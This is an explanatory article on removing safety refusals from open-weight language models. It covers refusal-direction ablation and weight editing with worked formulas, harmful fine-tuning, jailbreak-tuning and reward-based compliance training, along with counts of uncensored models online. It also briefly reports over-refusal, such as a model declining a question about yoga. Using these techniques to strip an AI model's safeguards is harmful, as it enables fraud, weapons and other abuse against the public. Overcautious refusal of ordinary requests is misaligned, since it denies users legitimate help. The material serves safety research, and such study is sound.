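# Removing a language model's refusals compared with training it to comply with harmful requests

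## What refusal is and the two ways of attacking it

A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines a request. Companies that build chat models train them to refuse requests for harmful help, such as planning a fraud or making a weapon. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download a copy and remove the refusals. There are two main ways to do this. Refusal ablation deletes the internal signal that triggers a refusal. Compliance training, a group of related methods, trains the model further until it answers the harmful requests it used to decline.

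In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. The unmodified model briefly declined and offered other help. After they deleted its refusal signal, the model wrote the article as a tabloid exposé, leaving a blank for the president's name. A copy trained to comply would also write an article, and a reader might not be able to tell from the two articles alone which attack had produced each one.

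Ablation and compliance training can also produce similar harmfulness scores while changing a model in different ways. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) applied ablation and two forms of compliance training to separate copies of two small models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. All the altered copies scored close to 5 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, but they differed in general ability, in how well they could still recognize harmful requests, and in how much their internal workings had changed.

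### Training, weights and directions

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not consistently refuse requests. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. This includes safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Developers do this with example conversations, or with reinforcement learning, which rewards the replies that human raters prefer and so makes them more likely. According to Kabir and Tiganj, refusals are fragile because safety training is applied to a model that already has its abilities, and what it adds is easy to reverse.

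A model's parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) likens them to the knobs and dials of a machine. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and change. A company that keeps its weights private can filter what goes into and comes out of the model, and can cut off customers who abuse it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) points out that these measures don't constrain someone who runs the model on a private computer. The only protection left is what the developer has built into the weights, usually by training the model to refuse harmful requests.

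A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, change with every input. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, the most important activations form the residual stream, which has one long vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. As Arditi and colleagues describe it, the vector starts as a numerical code for the token. Each layer computes something from it and from the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

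An activation is a vector of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a fixed arrow in that space, and every activation lies some distance along it. Many researchers suspect that models store concepts as directions, so that the distance along one arrow tracks, say, how cheerful a text is. A refusal direction is found by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 chat models, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Deleting it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it to the activations made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model from Google declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Later work cited by Kabir and Tiganj suggests that refusal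 may involve several directions, so a single refusal direction is a useful simplification.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, adjusting its weights slightly to make the desired outputs more likely. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, a low-rank change that acts along only a few directions in each weight matrix. The add-on can be kept in a separate file or merged into the weights. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports that one team used LoRA to remove most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

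### What each attack specifies

The two attacks differ most in what the attacker has to specify. For ablation, the attacker supplies harmful and harmless requests but no answers. The attacker uses these requests only to find the refusal direction, then removes that direction from the activations as the model runs, or edits the weights so that no layer can write along it. People who share such models call the procedure "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. The edit removes a cause of refusal without specifying what the model should write instead. The model's answers come from the abilities and tendencies it already had, and nothing in the procedure selects for answers that are detailed, correct or even responsive.

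Compliance training selects for a particular replacement for refusal. In harmful fine-tuning, the attacker specifies that replacement word by word, pairing each harmful request with a compliant answer and training the model to imitate it. In harmful reinforcement learning, the attacker needs the requests but no written answers. The model writes its own answers, a judge model scores them for harmful compliance, and training makes the high-scoring kind more frequent.

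Some models do not fit clearly into either category. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by an AI security firm, describes a commercial service that commissioned a model whose maker used both fine-tuning and weight editing. An older practice is also hard to classify. *What Does Abliteration Actually Cost*, an online essay, dates uncensored models on the hosting site Hugging Face to at least 2023, when a developer removed the refusals from a general dataset and fine-tuned a model on the rest. This method deliberately trains a model to be helpful without teaching it when to refuse, but the data need not contain any harmful answers.

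Refusals can also weaken by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues distinguish intentional removal of safeguards, by fine-tuning on harmful data, from accidental removal, in which a user fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose and damages its safety training. The user may then publish the model without noticing. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports an experiment that took ablated models that had regained their refusals through new safety training and fine-tuned them only on harmless conversations. The restored safety disappeared. The paper suggests, without testing it, that the new safety training was easy to override because it was only a small update to an ablated model. If so, ordinary safety training may hold up better, although Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless data compromised normally trained models.

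Harmless fine-tuning changes the weights by the same process as compliance training, but it is a different method because its data don't specify how to respond to harmful requests. In that respect it is closer to ablation, since it weakens refusal without training the model to do anything specific in its place.

### Who can mount each attack

Ablation requires access to the model's weights. The attacker must read the model's activations to find the direction and then alter those activations or the weights, and ordinary customers of a closed model can do neither. Training doesn't always require this access, because some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads training examples, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer uses the altered model without holding its weights. Dombrowski and colleagues write that threats from changing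 weights or internal states apply exclusively to open-weight models, which is right for ablation but too strong for training. An attacker can try to submit harmful examples to a fine-tuning service. The provider can screen the examples, test the finished model and close the account, but no one can apply these controls to a downloaded copy.

For people who have the weights, skill and cost matter less than they used to. Ablation needs no training run, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that it takes less computation than fine-tuning. It used to require someone who understood the inside of a transformer, but 10a Labs reports that a program released in late 2025 reduced the work to a single command. Harmful fine-tuning still requires a supply of compliant answers, and harmful reinforcement learning still requires a judge and the computing power to generate and score many attempts.

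### How researchers measure the result

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The quickest way to estimate it is to search replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", which is how Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal score. They noted that a reply without such a phrase may still be incoherent or contain nothing harmful, so they added a safety score, for which a separate model trained to detect harmful content marks each reply as safe or unsafe. A rambling reply with no stock phrase would count as a non-refusal but would probably be marked safe.

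Harmfulness scores grade replies more finely. Kabir and Tiganj had a language model rate replies from 1 to 5. StrongREJECT, which Dombrowski and colleagues use, scores a reply on whether it complies, how specific it is and how convincing it is. In this literature, "compliance" means doing what the user asked, not following a safety policy. The choice of judge matters a good deal. Sokhansanj labelled 300 replies by hand and compared the judgments of five language models with those labels. On whether a reply complied, agreement ranged from 68.3% for the worst judge to 99.7% for the best, so scores from papers that use different judges can't safely be compared.

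Researchers test a model's general abilities before and after an attack to see what else the attack changed, typically with multiple-choice questions on school science or common-sense reasoning. Ability also affects how dangerous a model is, since one that agrees to everything but knows little is of little use to an attacker. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply a model's compliance rate by its accuracy on a test that stands in for dangerous knowledge. They call the increase in that product after someone removes the safeguards the "safety gap", and found that it widened as models got larger in the Llama and Qwen families.

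### How common altered models are

Sokhansanj found 8,608 modified repositories (roughly, folders that each hold one model) on Hugging Face, the main public host for open-weight models, in data collected up to 9 September 2025. Later papers often repeat this figure. The repositories belonged to 1,303 accounts and had at least 43 million downloads in total, about as many as a single popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had at the time.

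The count of 8,608 may include unaltered models, because Sokhansanj found the repositories by searching for keywords. These included "uncensored" and "jailbreak" but also "unlock" and "roleplay", and a model made for role-play may still have its safety training. He tested 20 of the models on 50 unsafe prompts, and they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. Unmodified models are therefore far from perfect, but the gap is good evidence that models of this kind work as labeled, although it doesn't establish that all 8,608 are altered.

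A newer and more careful count by 10a Labs covers January 2024 to early March 2026. A keyword search returned 17,727 candidates, and a language model then sorted them and rejected 30.3% as false hits. Of the 12,360 repositories left, only 3,471 were original altered models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies that other people had made to run on home computers, and the rest were harmful datasets and blends of several models. No human checked the sorting, so the error rate is unknown. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), used a different method and reached a slightly lower total. It started from a small set of known cases, mapped the links between models as a graph, and identified more than 11,000 uncensored models.

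*Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. The models in the 10a Labs count, including copies, make up a little under half a percent of that total, and the originals alone make up about one in 770. Each original has on average 2.4 copies, mostly under other people's accounts, so deleting the original does not remove the model from circulation. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious.

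Production is rising, and ablation accounts for much of the rise. People published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before the single-command program appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. By early 2026, more than half of the new originals came from that program. NPR reported over 6,000 ablated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, and cited research by NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, that found they now outnumber models altered by other methods. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, put the number at more than 6,500 in July, under a broader set of tags that included "uncensored". The totals differ because each counts different labels and may or may not include copies. The split between the two attacks is even less certain, because 21% of the originals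 that 10a Labs found carry no sign of how they were altered.

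## How deleting the refusal direction works

Refusal ablation removes one direction from a model's activations. If the activations on harmful and harmless requests differ mainly along that direction, the later layers should have little information left to distinguish the two kinds of request.

### Finding the direction

The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. To get these averages, Arditi and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the formatting tokens after each request, when the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its reply. Averaging cancels much of the variation in topic, length and wording within each set, and the subtraction leaves whatever the harmful requests have in common that the harmless ones lack.

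Repeating this at every layer and every formatting token gives many candidate vectors. The team tested the candidates on separate requests and picked one per model. Deleting the chosen vector had to make the model unlikely to refuse harmful requests while leaving its predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged, and adding the vector had to make the model likely to refuse harmless requests. The team also ruled out candidates from the final layers, because a vector there might encode only the first word of "I cannot", and deleting it would block that word without affecting the computation that led to it.

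Finally, they divided the chosen vector by its own length. The result, r, has length 1 and records only a direction.

### Removing it from an activation

For any activation h, the dot product r·h (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) measures how far h extends along r. This number is the component of h along r, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

h' = h − r(r·h)

The new activation h' has no component along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues apply the formula at every token position and throughout every layer, because otherwise a later layer could add the direction back.

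Suppose a toy model has only three numbers per activation, and its activations average (4, 1, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 1, −2) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 0, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0, 0.8). A harmful request with the activation (5, 2, 5) has a component along r of 0.6 × 5 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7r, which is (4.2, 0, 5.6), and leaves (0.8, 2, −0.6). The middle number does not change because r has a zero there.

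The harmless average has a component of −1 along r, so it moves only slightly, to (1.6, 1, −1.2). The harmful average has a component of 4 and ends at the same point. Removing r would merge the two averages whatever the numbers were, because they differ only along r.

An attacker could instead subtract one fixed vector from every activation. The table compares the two operations, using the difference (3, 0, 4) as the fixed vector.

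| Activation | Component along r | After ablation | After subtracting (3, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful request (5, 2, 5) | 7 | (0.8, 2, −0.6) | (2, 2, 1) |
| Harmful average (4, 1, 2) | 4 | (1.6, 1, −1.2) | (1, 1, −2) |
| Harmless average (1, 1, −2) | −1 | (1.6, 1, −1.2) | (−2, 1, −6) |

Subtraction turns the typical harmful activation into the typical harmless one, but it moves every activation by the same 5 units, including those with nothing to remove. This puts the average harmless activation far from where activations for either kind of request normally lie. Ablation removes only each activation's own component along the refusal direction, so it changes activations for harmful requests a lot and those for harmless ones a little. This is the main reason ordinary behavior mostly survives. In real models, Arditi and colleagues also found that ablation disturbed the prediction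 of ordinary text less than methods that add or subtract a vector.

The small effect on harmless requests isn't guaranteed, because ablation sets the component to zero, which may not be its normal value for those requests. If the harmless average had a component of −10 instead of −1, ablation would move harmless activations a long way. The published directions do little damage partly because the selection test rejected candidates that did more. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found that for many models, especially in the Qwen2.5 family, most candidate directions were unusable because their side effects were too large.

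### Building the deletion into the weights

The formula above has to run alongside the model. To make a model that anyone can download and use normally, an attacker changes the weights instead. Let W be a weight matrix whose output goes into the residual stream. The edited matrix is

W' = W − r rᵀ W

Here rᵀ is r written as a row, and rᵀW gives the component of each column of W along r. Subtracting r rᵀW from W removes that component from every column, just as it would be removed from an activation. With r = (0.6, 0, 0.8), a column (5, 2, 5) becomes (0.8, 2, −0.6).

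The two versions are equivalent because the residual stream is a running sum. Suppose the stream holds x, and a matrix W with input t adds Wt to it. Ablating the sum gives

(x + Wt) − r rᵀ(x + Wt) = (x − r rᵀx) + (W − r rᵀW)t

If x has no component along r, the first bracket is just x and the result is x + W't, which is what the edited matrix would have produced without ablation. This condition holds if every earlier contribution came from an edited matrix, starting with the one that turns tokens into vectors. The attacker therefore has to edit every matrix that writes to the stream. Each edit is a rank-one change, because everything it removes lies along a single direction.

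This equivalence does not hold in some newer designs. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 rescale the output of these matrices before adding it to the stream. The rescaling stretches some entries more than others, which can bring the direction back. In the toy model, (0.8, 2, −0.6) has no component along r, but doubling its first entry gives (1.6, 2, −0.6), which has a component of 0.48. When Young corrected one version of the edit for the rescaling, refusals of harmful requests fell by a further 3 to 20 percentage points in the four models he tested.

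### Evidence that the direction controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models in five families and concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They measured the log-odds that a reply would open with a typical refusal word, where zero means an even chance and negative numbers mean that a refusal is unlikely. Before any change, the harmful requests in the test scored above zero and the harmless ones scored below.

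After ablation, the average log-odds of refusing harmful requests ranged from −4.2 in Qwen 72B, about a 1.5% chance, to −14.4 in Gemma 2B. Adding the direction raised the average for harmless requests to between +0.1 in Llama-3 70B, barely better than even, and +7.7 in Llama-3 8B, a near certainty. These averages are all positive because the selection test accepted only directions that raised the harmless average above zero, but all 13 models had a direction that passed.

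In a more practical test, Arditi and colleagues applied the weight edit to six of the models, gave them 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set, and had a classifier judge their complete replies. The three Qwen models complied with 78% to 84% of the requests, up from 7% to 10% before the edit. The three Llama-2 models complied with only 4% to 23% with their default system prompt, a block of standing instructions that precedes the conversation, but with 61% to 80% without it.

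An attacker with the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the higher figures better indicate the risk. But the lower figures weaken the claim that refusal requires r. The edited Llama-2 models could not represent r, so the refusals that the system prompt brought back must have depended on something else. The prompt's wording does not fully explain this, since two edited Qwen models given the Llama-2 prompt still complied with more than 75% of requests. Llama-2 seems to respond more strongly to such instructions in general. Across 12 different system prompts, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with an average of 30% of requests, but its rate varied widely, while Qwen 7B averaged 77% and varied little.

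Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) ablated one direction in Llama-3.1-8B. This cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, while its refusals of ordinary harmless requests stayed at zero.

Some evidence suggests that the same direction also matters in unedited models. An adversarial suffix is a string of apparent nonsense that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues found that one such suffix reduced Qwen 1.8B's activation along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The suffix also affected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between token positions. The heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the harmful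 request to the suffix. This was one suffix in one small model, but it suggests that some text attacks interfere with the same signal as ablation.

It is less clear what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes what it does, and Arditi and colleagues accept that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead. Young cites work by Petrov in which comparing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics yielded no direction that controlled refusal. This suggests that the usual difference between averages partly reflects subject matter. A later section covers whether a model represents harm separately from refusal.

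### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof that deleting one direction is enough to switch off most refusals. The result doesn't show that this is the only such direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues used optimization to look for other refusal directions. They started from a random vector and, keeping the model's weights fixed, adjusted it until deleting it produced answers to harmful requests, adding it produced refusals of harmless ones, and deleting it changed little else. They then extended the search to regions they call concept cones. A cone consists of every combination λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … of a few perpendicular vectors b, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive. Negative values are excluded because they would point a direction away from refusal. Deleting any direction inside a true refusal cone should reduce refusals. The team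 found such cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew, particularly in small models.

The directions in a cone could still all reflect one mechanism, even if they are perpendicular. Deleting one direction leaves the component along a perpendicular one unchanged at first, but later layers combine and transform the whole activation. Wollschläger and colleagues found that deleting one direction early on weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore used a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if deleting either one left the other as strong as before at every layer. They still found several independent refusal directions. Each was weaker than the last, but in Gemma 2 2B, deleting four or more together worked better than deleting the single direction computed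 from the averages.

This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, though the paper acknowledges a limitation. The search optimized every direction toward the same target replies, and the harmful replies came from a model whose original refusal direction had already been ablated. The search may therefore have missed mechanisms that other targets would reveal.

*SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2025) dropped the requirement that directions be perpendicular. Its method spreads a grid of points over the activations from harmful prompts, so that each point represents one region of them, and subtracts the average harmless activation from each point. With a single point, this is the same as Arditi and colleagues' method. With many points, it produces a set of similar directions, and an automated search picks two to seven of them to delete.

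Deleting several directions led to more compliance with harmful requests than deleting one in all eight models tested. Compliance rose from 81% to 88% in Qwen 7B and from 15% to 88% in Llama-3 8B. Most of the gain in Llama-3 8B came from the second direction, since deleting two was enough to reach 82%. In Llama-2 7B, compliance was only 7.5% after deleting two directions and 59% after deleting seven.

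The size of these gains is uncertain, because the single-direction results look weak. Piras and colleagues got 0% for Llama-2 7B with one direction, and note that they could not reproduce the 22.6% Arditi and colleagues reported. The comparison also favors the new method, which tried many combinations and kept those a judge scored highest, while the single direction had no comparable search. Several directions probably work better than one, but some of the improvement may come from the more extensive search.

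Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as lacking an ability or getting a request too vague to answer. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different. When they deleted the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories.

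When Joad and colleagues added any one of the directions, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. For example, one direction led a model to stress that it was not human, while another led it to say that it did not understand. The team also broke the activations down into many small features and found a core that the categories shared, along with features specific to one or a few categories.

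The shared core helps explain why deleting a single direction can work so well. When Joad and colleagues computed a direction by averaging requests from all 11 categories, deleting it reversed between 70% and 87% of refusals across three models. Directions from single categories mostly did far worse on the same mixed test. The safety direction reversed only 2% to 14%, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse of safety refusals in their other experiment. Still, the result from the mixed set suggests that how broadly a direction works depends heavily on the variety of requests used to compute it.

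A model may also refuse harmless requests by mistake, such as declining to translate a sentence because it mentions violence. Maskey and colleagues found that the directions behind these mistaken refusals varied with the task and only partly overlapped with the main refusal direction. Ablating the main direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones, so doing so is a poor way to fix an overcautious model.

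These studies support a narrower version of the original claim. Deleting one direction is often enough to remove most safety refusals, but refusal as a whole involves several related signals.

### Whether newer models are harder to ablate

If developers had learned to spread refusal more widely through their models, deleting one direction should work less well on recent releases. The developer of a newer editing method claims this is happening. In November 2026, Young tested the claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release. He edited every model with several direction-based methods and with the newer method, which optimizes a change to each chosen weight matrix instead of estimating a direction. Each method had the same number of attempts and the same limit on how much it could alter the first word of the model's responses to harmless requests. He counted how many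 of 972 harmful requests the edited models still refused.

The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. A positive number after an edit means the newer model kept more of its refusals.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After the direction-free edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
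| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Only the OLMo pair clearly fits the claim. The two unedited models refused about equally often, but one direction-based method left the older model refusing 4% of harmful requests and the newer one 65%. The cause is unknown. Young points to an experiment on a much smaller OLMo model in which training on more varied refusal openings made single-direction ablation less effective, but he did not test that explanation on this pair.

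The evidence from the other pairs is weaker. In both Qwen pairs, the newer model already refused more before editing, by about as much as it did after direction-based edits. The small average increase for Gemma came entirely from requests for malicious code and reversed on the other test sets. Chance also has a large effect on the results. When Young repeated the edits on the smallest pair with a different random seed, the refusal rate typically changed by about 9 points and once by 25. Before any adjustment for the unedited models, the OLMo increase was the only difference between generations that exceeded this noise by both of his estimates.

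Resistance to one edit is also a poor predictor of resistance to others. The simplest single-direction edit failed completely on Gemma-4-31B, which still refused 90% of harmful requests, but the direction-free edit reduced that to 0.6%. Some edited models that other people had already published refused less often than Young's. One edited version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14% for the best of his, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, compared with 11%. The refusals left in his tests therefore partly reflect the limits he set on the search. Removal has become harder for some combinations of model and method, but there is no general trend. Even the OLMo model that best resisted direction-based edits lost nearly all its refusals to someone else's edit.

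### What ablation cannot add

The weight edit contains no information beyond the refusal direction r, so it cannot add facts or skills, and it does not reward good answers. More elaborate methods use extra information, but only to choose what to delete. Piras and colleagues use a judge to choose among directions, and Wollschläger and colleagues use sample answers to find one. Neither method trains the model to write better replies.

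Two replies that Arditi and colleagues recorded show that an ablated model can stop refusing without giving harmful help. An ablated Llama-3 70B corrected the premise when asked for irrefutable proof that the Earth is flat, and explained how we know that it is round. An ablated Gemma 7B responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial by confidently describing a mixture based on baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which are common ingredients of bath bombs. The safety classifier marked both replies as harmless. In Young's much larger test, a classifier judged 75% of the non-refusals harmful, and the other quarter did not give the harmful help requested.

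## How harmful compliance is trained in

Unlike ablation, compliance training trains the model toward a target, which is either a set of written answers to imitate or a score for the answers the model writes itself. The choice of target affects what the model learns besides compliance.

### Imitating written answers

Harmful fine-tuning uses the same objective as ordinary fine-tuning, the cross-entropy loss. For a request x and a written answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, the loss is

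L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to one token of the written answer, given the request and the answer's preceding tokens. The loss would be zero if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and it rises as the tokens become less likely. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

The opening of a reply largely decides whether it will be a refusal. Suppose a model facing a harmful request gives a probability of 0.95 to a refusal opening, 0.04 to a compliant opening and 0.01 to everything else. The model computes these probabilities from a raw score for each option. If the training answer starts with the compliant opening, the loss pushes that opening's score up by 1 minus its probability, which is 0.96. It pushes each other option's score down by that option's probability, which is 0.95 for the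 refusal and 0.01 for the rest.

The table shows what happens if the scores move by exactly these amounts once, and then a second time after recalculating the push. The last row shows an idealized ablation that only deletes the refusal option.

| | Refusal opening | Compliant opening | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| After one training step | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| After two training steps | 42% | 56% | 2% |
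| After idealized ablation | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Removing the refusal leaves the ratio of compliant openings to other openings at 4 to 1, so one reply in five starts in some other way, perhaps with a question, a change of subject or nonsense. Training raises the ratio to about 11 to 1 after the first step and 24 to 1 after the second. If training continued, the compliant opening would take nearly all the probability.

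Real attacks are less precise than this. Ablation alters activations throughout the model, so it can also disturb the balance among the remaining options. Training changes the weights, usually in much smaller steps, which changes the scores. The model uses the same weights to answer every request, so training on a few harmful requests can change its responses to requests that were not in the data.

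The loss also covers the rest of the answer after the opening. In an answer of 300 tokens, most of the terms come after the model has begun to comply, and they train it to reproduce the example's content and style. The loss weights false statements the same as true ones, but a false statement may have more influence. The push on each token is 1 minus its current probability, so imitation changes the model most where the example differs from what the model would have written. If the model already gives the correct word a probability of 0.9, the push on that word is only 0.1. If the example instead contains a wrong word with a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99.

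Some results in *HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) look like effects of this copying. The team had another uncensored model write the harmful answers, then fine-tuned five models on them. The fine-tuned models often kept disclaimers or avoided a direct answer even while producing harmful content. In models that normally reason in writing before they answer, the reasoning became empty. The models probably learned to leave it out because the examples contained none, although the paper does not test this.

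### The first experiments, and refusals lost by accident

Much of the later work builds on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat, whose weights are public, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They then gave both models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and counted the replies that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for harmfulness.

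The most direct attack trained models on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Ten examples raised the share of maximally harmful replies from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% in Llama-2. With 50 examples, Llama-2's share rose to about 80%. The test requests did not overlap with the training data, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests beyond those in the training examples.

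A second dataset contained nothing harmful. Its ten conversations trained the model to adopt the persona of a completely obedient assistant and carry out innocent requests in that role. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave maximally harmful replies to 87.3% of the test requests, and Llama-2 to as many as 72.1%. These rates apply to tests that addressed the models by the persona's name and repeated its instructions. With the same instructions, both models scored 0% before training, so the instructions alone were not enough to produce these replies.

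In the third experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, as a business with no harmful intent might do when adapting a chatbot. The share of maximally harmful replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one collection and from 4.5% to 23.9% with another. In Llama-2, it rose from almost zero to between 12% and 19%. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected. Mixing examples of refusals into the first collection reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to around 20%, still well above the original 5.5%.

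The paper offers two explanations for these accidental losses of refusals. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be helpful may directly weaken its competing tendency to refuse. The cross-entropy loss is compatible with both explanations because it has no term for preserving refusals, and every example in an ordinary instruction dataset shows a request followed by an answer.

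Newer models may be less prone to this. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that harmless data alone had only a limited effect on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B across a range of training conditions. But they used a different kind of harmless data and a different harmfulness test, so the results do not show that developers have fixed the problem. Microsoft (2026) still advises teams that adapt a model to test its safety as well as its abilities, because a small amount of training can change its safety without visibly harming its abilities.

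### Jailbreak-tuning

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, for example by telling the model that refusing is not allowed. Jailbreak-tuning adds such a prompt to the harmful requests in the training data, and the attacker uses the same prompt again when querying the trained model. The loss formula stays the same, but x now includes the jailbreak, so the model learns to comply when that kind of prompt is present.

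Murphy and colleagues tested this on two open-weight models and on models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered for fine-tuning at the time. The most effective type of jailbreak-tuning consistently raised StrongREJECT scores close to the maximum. Harmful fine-tuning without a jailbreak gave lower and more variable scores. Using a jailbreak only after ordinary harmful fine-tuning produced only part of the effect, so including the jailbreak during training matters.

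The team does not know why using jailbreaks in training helps so much. Jailbreaks that worked better on models before this training also tended to work better in training, which may be because they make the model more likely to comply from the start. That can't be the full explanation, because in some models an irrelevant trigger phrase that doesn't work as a jailbreak also made the attack more severe. The evidence for the correlation is also thin, since few of the prompts had much effect on models before training. A high StrongREJECT score also doesn't show that the content of a reply is correct.

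### Rewarding the model's own answers

The main studies of harmful reinforcement learning use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which developers normally use to make models more capable or better behaved. Microsoft explains that changing what GRPO rewards is enough to make it work against safety training.

For each request, GRPO takes a group of the model's answers and converts the judge's scores for them into advantages:

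A = (r − r̄) / s

Here r is the score of one answer, r̄ is the average score in the group and s is the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose three of four answers are refusals that score 1 and the fourth complies and scores 5. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.73, so the advantage is about −0.58 for each refusal and +1.73 for the compliant answer. Training then makes the tokens of the compliant answer more likely and those of the refusals less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

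An answer's advantage measures only how its score compares with the others in its group. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 2 give the same advantages as 1, 1, 1 and 5, so early in training a vague, hedged answer can be reinforced as strongly as a complete one. Once most answers comply, the comparison favors those the judge scores as complying most fully, so training keeps pushing the model toward fuller compliance after it has stopped refusing.

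If all four answers are refusals with the same score, their advantages are zero and the group provides no signal to learn from. A model that refuses 95% of the time will produce at least one answer that isn't a refusal in about 19% of groups of four. The method therefore depends on the model already complying sometimes, at least in part. Harmful fine-tuning doesn't require this, because the training data supplies the compliant answer.

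Averaged over the four sampled answers, the push on the opening token's score is about +0.43 for the compliant opening and −0.43 for the refusal opening. The score for "anything else" does not change, since none of the answers began that way. Imitation pushes the opening in the same direction, as the earlier example shows. The two methods differ more in the text that follows, where imitation trains the model on someone else's words and reward trains it on words it has just produced.

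### Why a model's own answers may disturb it less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the objectives for imitation and reinforcement learning in nearly the same form. Imitation minimizes the average of −log p(y | x) over answers y from an outside source. Reinforcement learning minimizes the average of −A log p(y | x) over answers from the model itself. The objectives differ in where the answers come from and in the advantage A, which can be negative and so push the model away from bad answers.

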